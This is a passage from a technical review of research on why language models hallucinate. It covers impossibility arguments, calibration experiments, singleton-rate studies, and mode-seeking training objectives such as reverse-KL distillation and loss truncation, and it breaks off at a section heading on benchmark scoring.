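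Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. Every possible model and every possible question gets a number, and the right answer to each question is defined to differ from the output of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) concludes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's result that models cannot eliminate hallucination by their own reasoning, and that developers need outside help such as searchable databases and human checks.

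Kalavasis and colleagues object that this definition of hallucination is much stronger than the usual one, which makes impossibility far easier to prove. They point out that no model can be sure of predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones if both continuations are possible. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that hallucination is inevitable but deny that this explains the problems people have with real models. The diagonal argument proves only that each model will get some question wrong, and users might almost never ask that question.

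Kalai and colleagues reply with the example of their table and calculator, a system that abstains whenever it has no answer. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because later training can move a model away from calibration.

The two sides disagree mainly about abstention. Taken literally, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the true function gives a different answer, so the table would hallucinate constantly. Under the usual definition, an abstention makes no false claim, so Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can avoid hallucination entirely. But their example handles only a fixed set of questions and simple calculations. If it has 80 of the 100 birthdays, it leaves one question in five unanswered, and it can answer more without guessing only if somebody supplies the missing dates.

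## Do trained models behave as the theory predicts?

Experiments cannot refute the theorems, which hold for any model that meets their assumptions, but they can show whether real models are calibrated and whether their rate of false statements follows the singleton rate minus the miscalibration. Base models are well calibrated on short factual and mathematical questions. Experiments on singletons mostly find an effect in the direction the theory predicts, but they use small models or specially built training sets.

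### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Researchers usually check calibration by grouping a model's answers by the probability the model gave them and plotting the share of right answers in each group. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plots of this kind, for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, and the later training made its calibration worse. OpenAI also found that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. Worse calibration and better factuality together are consistent with the theory, but post-training changes a model in too many ways for the plots to show that one caused the other.

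Some models' probabilities match their accuracy much better than others'. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time.

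All of these figures concern the probability of a single letter, such as A or B, but the case that matters for hallucination is when a model writes the answer itself. If an exam asks for a stranger's birthday and offers four dates, a calibrated model with no information gives each date 25 per cent and is right a quarter of the time. If it has to write the date itself, it is right once in 365 attempts. Researchers also can't look up a single probability for a free answer, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

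### Calibration at the level of meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the answers amount to "Paris", 10 to "Rome" and 5 to "Berlin", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70 per cent. A model calibrated in this sense is right on 70 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent.

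The training loss isn't defined in terms of meanings, so it isn't obvious why a base model should pass this test. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the argument for a small δ. Suppose that on questions where the model is 70 per cent confident, its top answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of that answer until they total 60 per cent would lower the average loss on those questions by 0.023 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

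They do not prove that training finds these adjustments. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement the network could easily learn, and they cite partial theoretical support for this. The adjustments are difficult because a language model writes one token at a time. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first word, before it has written any of the answer. It can do so only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris, though this estimate doesn't require information about whether Paris is correct.

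This argument predicts that calibration should fail when a model cannot estimate its answer in advance. A base model that answers a simple question directly probably can, but one that works through a mathematical problem step by step usually cannot, because it reaches the answer only at the end of the working. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise cross-entropy.

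Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, contains questions chosen because OpenAI's models did poorly on them. Each prompt began with five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning.

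Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. Size made no noticeable difference, even below a billion parameters. More accurate models were not better calibrated either, so a base model can be calibrated on hard questions and still get most of them wrong.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Mistral-7B became much less well calibrated after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. Before DPO, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, still using cross-entropy, were both fairly well calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise shows significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 after DPO.

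Written reasoning also disturbed calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but the confidence is only 60 per cent. On the easier set of problems, the most common answer was nearly always correct, while the confidence stayed well below 100 per cent.

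To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed in each of the three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration errors were large when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

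This is good evidence that maximum likelihood produces calibration about meanings as well as tokens, but the test covers only the most common answer to each question. The hallucination theorems require a slightly different kind of calibration, which Kalai and Vempala define over every factoid a model might state, including the enormous number of unlikely ones that include most falsehoods. Fifty samples reveal little about those. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, the most common date among 50 answers usually appears twice, so the test would record 4 per cent confidence in a date that is right 0.3 per cent of the time.

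The explanation also requires the questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They did not measure δ, and every prompt included five questions with answers, so the results provide little evidence about how often base models abstain.

### Film facts and bigram models

The other half of the theory, besides calibration, is that falsehoods follow the singleton rate. To test this, an experimenter has to know every fact in the source and how often it occurs, and nobody has this information for ordinary text. Miao and Kearns therefore built their own source. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and copied each fact a random number of times. They then drew 10,000 examples from this collection, trained a model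 on them and had it generate 10,000 new lists. They counted any list that did not match a true fact as a hallucination.

The number of copies of each fact controls the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that drawing this number from a Gaussian or Poisson distribution gave too narrow a range of singleton rates, because most facts then had a similar number of copies. They chose the Pareto distribution, in which a few facts have very many copies and most have few. The share of facts with more than x copies is x^(−γ), where the experimenter chooses γ. With γ = 1, one fact in ten has more than ten copies, and with γ = 3, only one in a thousand does. A low γ therefore produces many repetitions and few singletons.

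The models were bigram models, which generate each item in the list based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miao and Kearns put the slope at about one half in the final version of the study, published in February 2026.

A slope below one doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. If every training example is a singleton and only half of the output is false, the bound implies that miscalibration is at least about a half. Miao and Kearns tried to estimate exact coefficients for the singleton rate and miscalibration, rather than check the inequality itself. They claim only a qualitative relationship because the coefficients varied too much between models and data sets.

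Bigram models need so little compute that Miao and Kearns could train thousands of them, and their miscalibration can be computed exactly. But a bigram model makes mistakes that a modern network would not. Suppose the corpus contains one drama from 1994 and one from 2003. Once the model has written "Drama", it chooses the year from that word alone, without using the film's title, so it picks the wrong year half the time even though both facts were in its training data. Its false statements combine pieces of its training text, like the invented cities of the model that chose two words independently.

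Changing γ affects these splices too. When a few facts make up most of the corpus, there are fewer ways to combine them wrongly, so the hallucination rate would fall even if missing facts had no effect. Models that used more than one previous item hallucinated less on the same kind of data, although the general relationship with singletons remained. The bigram results therefore combine errors from missing facts with errors from a crude model, without showing how large each part is.

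For cases where the true frequencies are unknown, Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound that replaces the miscalibration with √(KL/2). Here KL is the forward KL from the frequencies in the training examples to the model's probabilities, computed over groups of facts with similar probabilities. In their bigram experiments, this divergence was strongly correlated with the true miscalibration. However, the inequality as stated cannot hold for every model. A model that only recites its training examples matches their frequencies exactly, so its divergence is zero and the inequality implies that it hallucinates at nearly the singleton rate, but such a model never hallucinates. Frequencies measured on fresh examples would differ from the model's probabilities, because the model gives no probability to the new facts in those examples.

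### Repeating some of the training examples

If calibration forces a model to invent facts, making the model less calibrated in the right way should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by counting some training examples more than once after fixing the singleton rate. With 5,000 training examples, counting 312 of them one extra time raised the bigram model's miscalibration and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. The effect was strongest when singletons were common. It disappeared when they duplicated the whole corpus, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

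They then repeated the experiment with neural networks, using invented biographies that each gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, early language models that are tiny by 2026 standards. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. The networks hallucinated less and learned faster when more of the biographies were repeated, as the theory suggests.

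In their main test of repetition, Miao and Kearns used the small T5 model and data with a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent. They trained the model normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent, while miscalibration rose. Other settings reduced hallucination by up to 62 per cent but required two and a half times the usual computation. Repeating examples at the beginning of training had no lasting effect on hallucination.

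The timing reversed with GPT-2, where repetition at the beginning reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent and repetition at the end increased it. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither kind of model. Miao and Kearns attribute the difference to architecture, since T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, while GPT-2 uses a single network for both. Most chatbots have the GPT-2 design, so the smaller reduction is more relevant to them. The reversal also shows that miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination.

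Miao and Kearns measured how often the model hallucinated in biographies it wrote freely. They also gave it prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is" and checked whether the most likely completion was right. Repeating examples late in training made the biographies more truthful but left the completion errors at about their earlier level, whereas ordinary training would have continued to reduce them.

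The likely reason is that the model wrote more often about the people whose biographies it had seen repeatedly. In Das and Srivastava's terms, it innovated less. This helps a developer who wants any true biography, but it does little for a user who asks about somebody else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic researchers amplified one feature inside the network.

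Miao and Kearns's results still count against routinely removing every duplicate from a training corpus. But developers remove duplicates partly so that models learn general patterns instead of memorising passages, and Miao and Kearns did not test whether repetition harms skills such as arithmetic. They chose the repeated examples at random and suggest that repeating singletons would work better. Repeating singletons may affect recall, but it would not add any of the missing facts.

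### Singletons and scientific discoveries

New truths come from the same missing mass as falsehoods, so a corpus with more singletons should give a model more opportunity to produce both. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with two much larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, a model had to name a material from its chemical elements, its required properties and a description of its crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the other task, the model had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would change the sequence's activity in three cell types by specified amounts.

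Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten points. For materials, each set had 10,000 examples, and a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared once. They then trained the models on 4,000 further examples with written reasoning. They counted a discovery only if the model produced the exact recorded answer.

Discoveries rose with the singleton rate in both tasks and both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 per cent of the test materials when there were no singletons and 27.8 per cent when every example was a singleton. Allowing more reasoning raised the number of discoveries at every singleton rate but did not remove the trend.

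As the theory predicts, discoveries and hallucinations both became more common as the singleton rate rose when the model was tested on unused examples from the 2024 database. But on the materials added later, hallucinations became less common as the rate rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the source, since the newer materials use noticeably different proportions of the elements. The model was already proposing formulas absent from its training set 98 to 99 per cent of the time, so additional discoveries could only replace hallucinations. "Hallucination" is also too harsh a word for some of these answers, because a formula that meets every requirement still counts as one if it differs from the recorded material.

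Calibration also mattered. After one pass through the second set of examples, gpt-oss-20b's calibration error was about the same at every singleton rate. After three or five passes, the error grew with the singleton rate and the number of discoveries stopped rising. Repetition helped when singletons were rare but did harm when they were common. This agrees with the limits Uzunoglu and colleagues derived, in which miscalibration weakens the link between singletons and discoveries. It also suggests that repeating examples to prevent hallucination could lead to fewer discoveries.

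It is less clear that missing mass explains the main result. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass only when the examples are independent draws from the source, and Uzunoglu and colleagues chose their examples to reach a particular rate. A set that covers 10,000 combinations of elements once each has a singleton rate of 100 per cent, while a set that covers 5,000 combinations twice each has a rate of zero, yet the first set may well leave less of the database unseen. The model might simply learn more from varied examples.

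Uzunoglu and colleagues tested part of this objection by fixing the number of different combinations at 5,000. At a singleton rate of zero, each combination appeared twice. At 40 per cent, 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so the number of different combinations cannot fully explain the rise.

In another experiment, they trained gpt-oss-20b on materials and DNA together and varied the singleton rate only in the DNA examples. The model generally found more materials when more of the DNA examples were singletons, though not at every step. This result is harder to explain by missing mass, because unseen DNA edits contain no information about unseen materials. Perhaps singletons in one subject make a model more likely to propose new answers in another, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

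### Counting singletons in a real corpus

None of these experiments compares the number of singletons in a large base model's training text with how often that model states falsehoods. Such a test would require a model with published training text. The experimenters would have to recognise the same fact in different wordings and decide how to treat copies that the developers had already removed. They would then have to let the base model write freely, check its claims and estimate its miscalibration, which Kalai and Vempala think may be impossible to compute exactly. Restricting the test to one type of fact, such as birthdays, would make it easier.

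Earlier studies that Uzunoglu and colleagues cite do connect errors to real pretraining text. These studies found that models recall facts much less reliably when the facts are rare in the training data, and that larger models still have this weakness. This is evidence about how well models remember facts they have seen, not about the missing mass.

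## Would a mode-seeking objective produce fewer falsehoods?

A mode-seeking objective can make a weak model invent fewer facts, and it can stop a model from copying rare errors in its training text. It cannot supply facts missing from that text, such as a person's birthday. Most experiments with such objectives measured the quality of the generated text, and few measured its factual accuracy.

### What training on the reverse KL requires

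To reduce the reverse KL, a training program has the model write a text x, scores it by log p(x) − log q(x), and makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the model writes a sentence one time in a hundred (q = 0.01) and people write it one time in ten thousand (p = 0.0001), the score is −4.61. The program can compute q(x) from the model, but a corpus doesn't give it p(x).

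Developers can therefore use this objective only where they have a substitute for p. In distillation, the teacher model gives a probability for any text. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the text. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the model's text from human text. A perfect discriminator trained on equal amounts of both would give each text a probability D = p/(p + q) of being human, so D/(1 − D) would equal the missing ratio p/q.

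Adversarial training has worked badly for text. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, tested a published adversarial model for generating headlines. It scored 0.003 on a measure that approaches 1 as a model's output becomes indistinguishable from human writing, while plain sampling from a maximum-likelihood model scored 0.55.

### Leaving out what the model predicts worst

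Kang and Hashimoto's method needs no stand-in for p. It trains the model on human text as usual but drops the examples with the highest loss, which push a maximum-likelihood model most strongly to cover everything.

They developed it for a program that writes news headlines. Of the 300 headlines they read from the training data, 35 per cent contained something that the article did not support. One headline said Microsoft was releasing an upgrade on "Thursday", although the text supplied to the model named no day. Training on such headlines teaches the model to name a day even when it has to guess which one.

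Such guesses raise the loss. Even a model that expects a weekday at the end of the headline incurs a loss of about log 7, or 1.95 nats, if it cannot infer which day. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 for the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80 per cent contained unsupported facts.

Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad, and the model can learn grammar even from a headline with an unsupported fact. The program then ignores every example whose loss is above a cutoff, which it estimates as the loss that a fraction c of the last 10,000 examples exceed. For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6. Since only about 35 per cent of the headlines had unsupported facts, the program must also have ignored many sound ones.

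They justify the method with a bound on the total variation distance between the model's distribution q and the human distribution p:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p′||q) + 2c + c²

where p′ is the human distribution after the removal of a fraction c. But total variation distance never exceeds 1, and with c = 0.6 the last two terms already add up to 1.56. The bound guarantees nothing at the setting they used for headlines, so the case for the method rests on the experiment.

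Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline the article contained:

| Headlines | Mean factuality rating |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.63 |
| Ordinary model, plain sampling | 2.96 |
| Ordinary model, two likeliest tokens at each step | 3.29 |
| Ordinary model, top-p sampling with p = 0.4 | 3.42 |
| Ordinary model, beam search | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |

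Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial headlines at each step. Rejection sampling here means generating many headlines and choosing one at random from the 10% with the highest probability under the model.

This is a measured gain in factuality, but Kang and Hashimoto rated truncation only together with rejection sampling, and they did not rate rejection sampling on the ordinary model. The table therefore doesn't show how much truncation contributed. Beam search, with no change to the training, achieved about two thirds of the improvement over plain sampling.

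Combining truncation with rejection also removed nearly all the variety. Plain sampling scored 0.98 on a diversity measure, truncation alone scored 0.88, and the combination scored 0.12. Truncation alone balanced quality and variety much better, raising the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70, but that score reflects how good people thought the headlines were, not whether the articles supported them.

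Loss truncation suits headlines because a headline doesn't have to name a day, and a model that learns to leave the day out is in effect abstaining. On a general corpus, it would tend to drop documents that state rare facts, since those are also hard to predict. The model might then make fewer claims of that kind, but it would also learn fewer facts.

### Weighting errors by their size

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, try to minimise total variation distance more directly. This distance gives equal weight to probability missing from true text and probability added to false text. Moving 10 per cent of a perfect model's probability to falsehoods raises the distance from zero to 0.10. Cutting a true continuation from 1 per cent to zero raises it to only 0.01, although the same change makes the forward KL infinite.

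Exact computation would again require p, so they approximate the distance by giving each token's usual loss a weight:

weight = q/(γ + (1 − γ)q)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is maximum likelihood. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has weight 0.91, while one with probability 1/365 has weight 0.027. The model then learns little from any token to which it gave a low probability, whether the token is part of a misprint or a new fact.

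Ji and colleagues tested the method in a setting where p is known by training small networks on 10,000 image captions generated by another network. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Captions from the new method had a perplexity of 26.9 under the true distribution, against 31.6 for maximum likelihood. The two models predicted captions not used in training about equally well, so the new method did not reduce coverage.

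The method also improved translation, headlines and stories, but these results concern the quality of the text, not its factual accuracy. Headlines were scored by their overlap with the human-written headline, and the score rose from 35.7 to 36.2. Kang and Hashimoto found unsupported facts in about a third of the headlines they read from the same collection, and they warn that overlap scores encourage a model to imitate those too.

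The best value of γ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories, a difference Ji and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of stories. At the lower value, a date with a probability of 1/365 gets a weight of 0.996, so training treats it almost exactly as maximum likelihood does. A general corpus is at least as varied as a collection of stories, so a value of γ that suited it would probably change little about how a model learns facts.

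GOLD, one of the rival methods in the story test, concentrates more strongly on a few modes. Only 47 per cent of the four-word sequences in its stories were distinct, compared with about 84 per cent in the maximum-likelihood model's.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation makes the reverse KL practical because the teacher can assign a probability to anything the student writes. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters write responses to instructions, and scored each response by the sum of log [p/q] over its tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.

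This worked poorly without further changes. Small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They also learned to give empty responses, because each further token lowers the total score on average. Gu and colleagues therefore drew each token from a mixture of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student, and averaged the scores of later tokens instead of adding them. They also calculated each token's own part of the score exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary, which made training steadier.

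The resulting students beat those from standard distillation on overlap with reference answers, ratings by GPT-4 and human preferences. Gu and colleagues also report better calibration and a negligible loss of diversity. They argue that a student with limited capacity should concentrate on correct responses instead of trying to cover rare ones, and they mention truthfulness as a reason. But a rating of a whole response depends on style and relevance as well as accuracy, so the gains in quality do not show how many false statements the method removed.

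Agarwal and colleagues compared the two directions and mixtures of them. When the student summarized news articles at a sampling temperature of 1, the more mode-seeking objectives produced better but less varied summaries. The differences in quality shrank at lower temperatures and nearly disappeared with greedy decoding. Someone who only wants the student's most likely answer can therefore get much of the benefit of a mode-seeking objective by lowering the temperature instead.

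The best objective also depended on the task. Reverse KL was clearly better for training student models to follow many kinds of instructions, while forward KL did well on school mathematics. For translation, mixtures of the two beat both, though the advantage was smaller for larger students.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that distillation alone makes summaries more faithful to the articles, since the large teacher also invents things. They therefore combined it with a reward from another model, which judged whether the article implied the summary. This reward, not the direction of the KL, provided the information about which claims were unsupported. The student's summaries became more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, which was twelve times larger. Putting more weight on imitating the teacher improved the overlap with human summaries but reduced the gain in consistency.

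Some later methods are more selective about what the student imitates. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, give more weight to tokens where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident. They report accuracy up to 54.4 per cent higher than the original student's on ten reasoning benchmarks, and in four cases the student beat its teacher. The weighting makes sense for facts too, since it concentrates on what the teacher knows and the student doesn't, but they tested it on reasoning.

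*Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) presents a method for reducing hallucination in models that answer questions about images. The method first tries to remove hallucinations from the model's knowledge, then trains the model to imitate the purified version. This training uses the reverse KL because the forward KL could spread the model's probability between modes. The choice of KL can help only after the first step has identified what is false.

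### Do the two directions really behave differently?

The usual picture of mode-seeking comes from fitting one bell curve to data with two humps. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that this picture does not apply to distillation, where they find neither mode-seeking nor mass-covering behavior. They also find that the two directions of KL divergence share the same optimum, and that training with either one reaches it after enough passes through the data.

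A bell curve has only a position and a width, but a language model can give every token in its vocabulary its own probability. The student can therefore copy the teacher's probabilities exactly for any one context. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that training could settle only on this exact copy, whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimized.

But a student has to produce such lists for countless contexts with far fewer parameters than its teacher. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence requires enough capacity and perfect optimisation, which distillation rarely has. When the student is too small, the reverse KL makes it learn the teacher's dominant tokens and can stay low even if the student matches the other tokens badly. Wu, Tao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that developers seldom train long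 enough for the two directions to converge.

The direction of the KL divergence mainly affects what a student learns first and what it leaves out when it cannot learn everything. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, shows that for single tokens the forward KL mainly raises probabilities that are too low, while the reverse KL mainly lowers those that are too high. If a student gives a probability of 5 per cent to a date that its teacher rejects, the reverse KL lowers that probability more directly than the forward KL does. This can reduce falsehoods in a student whose teacher knows the answer.

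Even the practical advantage of the reverse KL depends on the temperature used in training. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) trained with higher temperatures, which flatten the distributions and give more weight to the teacher's less likely tokens. The reverse KL gave better results at a temperature of 1, but the forward KL was consistently better at higher temperatures on tests of instruction-following. They conclude that the common preference for the reverse KL came largely from comparisons that left out temperature.

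Several researchers now mix the two objectives. Wu, Tao and colleagues adjust the proportions during training and report better and more varied responses. According to the survey in *ARKD* (2026), *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds the forward KL where the teacher is very uncertain, to preserve variety. This makes sense when many continuations are good, but a teacher is just as uncertain about a stranger's birthday, and there the forward KL would train the student to guess from the same wide range of dates.

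A loss of variety can also harm later training. In the experiments of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), the reverse KL at first produced students that were better at mathematics. One scored about 45 per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematical problems, compared with about 40 per cent for a student trained with the forward KL. After further reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student fell to about 36 per cent, while the forward-KL student rose to about 45 per cent. The paper attributes this to the reverse-KL student's answers having become too similar for reinforcement learning to find better ones.

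### When a reward replaces the teacher

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus β KL(q||q₀), where q₀ is the model before this stage and β controls how closely q stays to it. The penalty is a reverse KL, so it might seem to be what makes such training narrow a model's answers. The best possible q has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

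q(x) = q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z

Here r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since q(x) is never zero where q₀(x) is positive, that paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. In practice this protection can be very weak. Suppose two good answers start out equally likely and receive rewards of 1 and 0.9. With β = 0.01, the first becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second.

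In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that people wrongly apply the textbook picture to this kind of training. The distribution that training aims for depends on the penalty, the reward, the starting model and β. They show that with a small β, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, this target tends to be concentrated under either direction of the KL. For the reverse KL, the formula implies that if two correct answers get the same reward and one was a hundred times as likely as the other before training, it remains a hundred times as likely afterward. They propose defining a target with many modes from the start.

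*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the answer, so that rare good answers count for more. Without a KL penalty, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to its reward. Three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 would have probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

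These targets suppress a falsehood only if it receives a lower reward. If all 365 dates received the same reward, their relative probabilities would not change, as with Huszár's judge.

### Seeking modes while writing

Developers can also change how a trained model picks its words without retraining it. The model's distribution then replaces p. The decoding method of Ji and colleagues stays close to the trained model in reverse KL while matching human writing on chosen measures. It multiplies the model's probability for each text by exp(−E), where E is a weighted sum of the text's scores on those measures. In practice, the program generates several candidate continuations and draws one with probability proportional to exp(−E).

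Although the method minimises a reverse KL, Ji and colleagues prove that it also lowers the cross-entropy loss on human text, by exactly the KL between the new distribution and the old one. The proof assumes the program can match the human averages exactly. The loss can fall because those averages contain information the model had failed to capture.

The same formula could use a measure of factual accuracy. The method would then make false candidates less likely, but the program would have to check each candidate against the facts.

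Truncating unlikely tokens at decoding also raised factuality ratings in Kang and Hashimoto's headline-generation test, both with top-p sampling and with sampling from only the two most likely tokens. The correct information was usually in the article the model was given, so cutting unlikely words could remove unsupported details. Truncation would not improve accuracy on a stranger's birthday if the model considers all 365 dates equally likely. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would keep 329 dates, which would include the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. When the correct date is kept, the model picks it one time in 329, so overall it is still right one time in 365.

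### Training on the closest match

Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026), in *Explorative Modeling*, propose a way to make a model commit to modes without changing the divergence. At each step, the model produces K candidates, and the program trains only the one closest to the real example x:

loss = smallest of J(y₁, x), …, J(y_K, x)

Here J measures the difference between a candidate and the example. When K = 1 and several examples are possible, a model does best by averaging them, which gives a blurred image or a single point between clusters. With more candidates, different ones can specialise in different modes.

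The method could help language models that fill in several words at once, which can mix two good answers into a bad one, like the invented cities. Gladstone and colleagues show such a model repeating "the" when K = 1 and writing better text as K grows. They report that the gains increased with scale across images, video and language, from 7 to 36 per cent as they added data. These results concern how well the models match their data.

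The loss above still favours coverage, because it requires some candidate near every real example. Gladstone and colleagues also describe a reverse form, which minimises over the real examples instead. Each generated sample then has to resemble only its nearest real example, and the model is not penalised for real examples that no sample resembles. Used alone, this form would therefore allow the model to drop modes.

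Neither form gives the model facts it lacks. If the model proposes 365 candidates for an unknown birthday, one for each date, the closest candidate always matches the true date and the loss falls to zero. But a user who receives one candidate at random still gets a guess.

### Concentration without knowledge

The birthday shows the main limit of mode-seeking. If each of the 365 dates is equally likely to be correct and the model gives date d a probability q(d), the chance that its answer is right is

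Σ (1/365) × q(d) = 1/365

The sum is the same for every q, because the probabilities add up to one. Concentration changes only how often the model repeats itself:

| How the model answers | Right | Wrong | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 dates equally | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Half on 14 March, the rest evenly | 0.3% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Always 14 March | 0.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

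The error is harder to notice when the model repeats it every time. Someone who asks the first model several times will see its answers disagree and may suspect that it is guessing. The model that always answers 14 March would count as 100 per cent confident under the test of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Concentrating probability on the most likely answer reduces falsehoods when the model has partial knowledge. Suppose that, given the evidence, three possible answers have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of being correct. A model that samples in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 per cent, of the time. A model that always chooses the most likely answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so false answers fall from 54 to 40 per cent. When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding from a calibrated base model can achieve this without a new training objective.

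A model's distribution also becomes narrower when it learns more. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model's entropy matches its cross-entropy loss, so larger models have lower entropy. Concentrating on one date makes a model more accurate if it does so because it has learned the date, but not if the objective merely forces it to pick one.

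In free text, a mode-seeking model can also avoid errors by writing mostly about well-known facts, similar to what happened when Miao and Kearns repeated some of the biographies in their training data. Its text would then be less varied, which is consistent with the theorems on validity and breadth. But the model can't choose a better-known subject when a user asks about a particular little-known person.

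For such a question, mode-seeking reduces falsehoods only if it leads the model to abstain. Minimising the reverse KL had this effect in the earlier example, where people wrote "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time. If people always abstain in those exact words, a model that gives its most likely complete answer would abstain too, because that answer has a probability of 1 per cent, while each possible date for a man whose birthday is missing has a probability of only about 0.27 per cent.

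The same rule gives a different result when applied one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, "March" has a probability of about 8 per cent as the first word, because it combines the probabilities of 31 dates, while "I" has only 1 per cent. Greedy decoding would therefore start with a month and end with a false date. The weighted loss of Ji and colleagues has the same problem at γ = 1, where it uses the probability of each correct token instead of its logarithm. A model minimizes this loss by putting all its probability on the most likely next token, which for this man is the name of a month.

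## Do benchmark scores reward guessing over abstaining?

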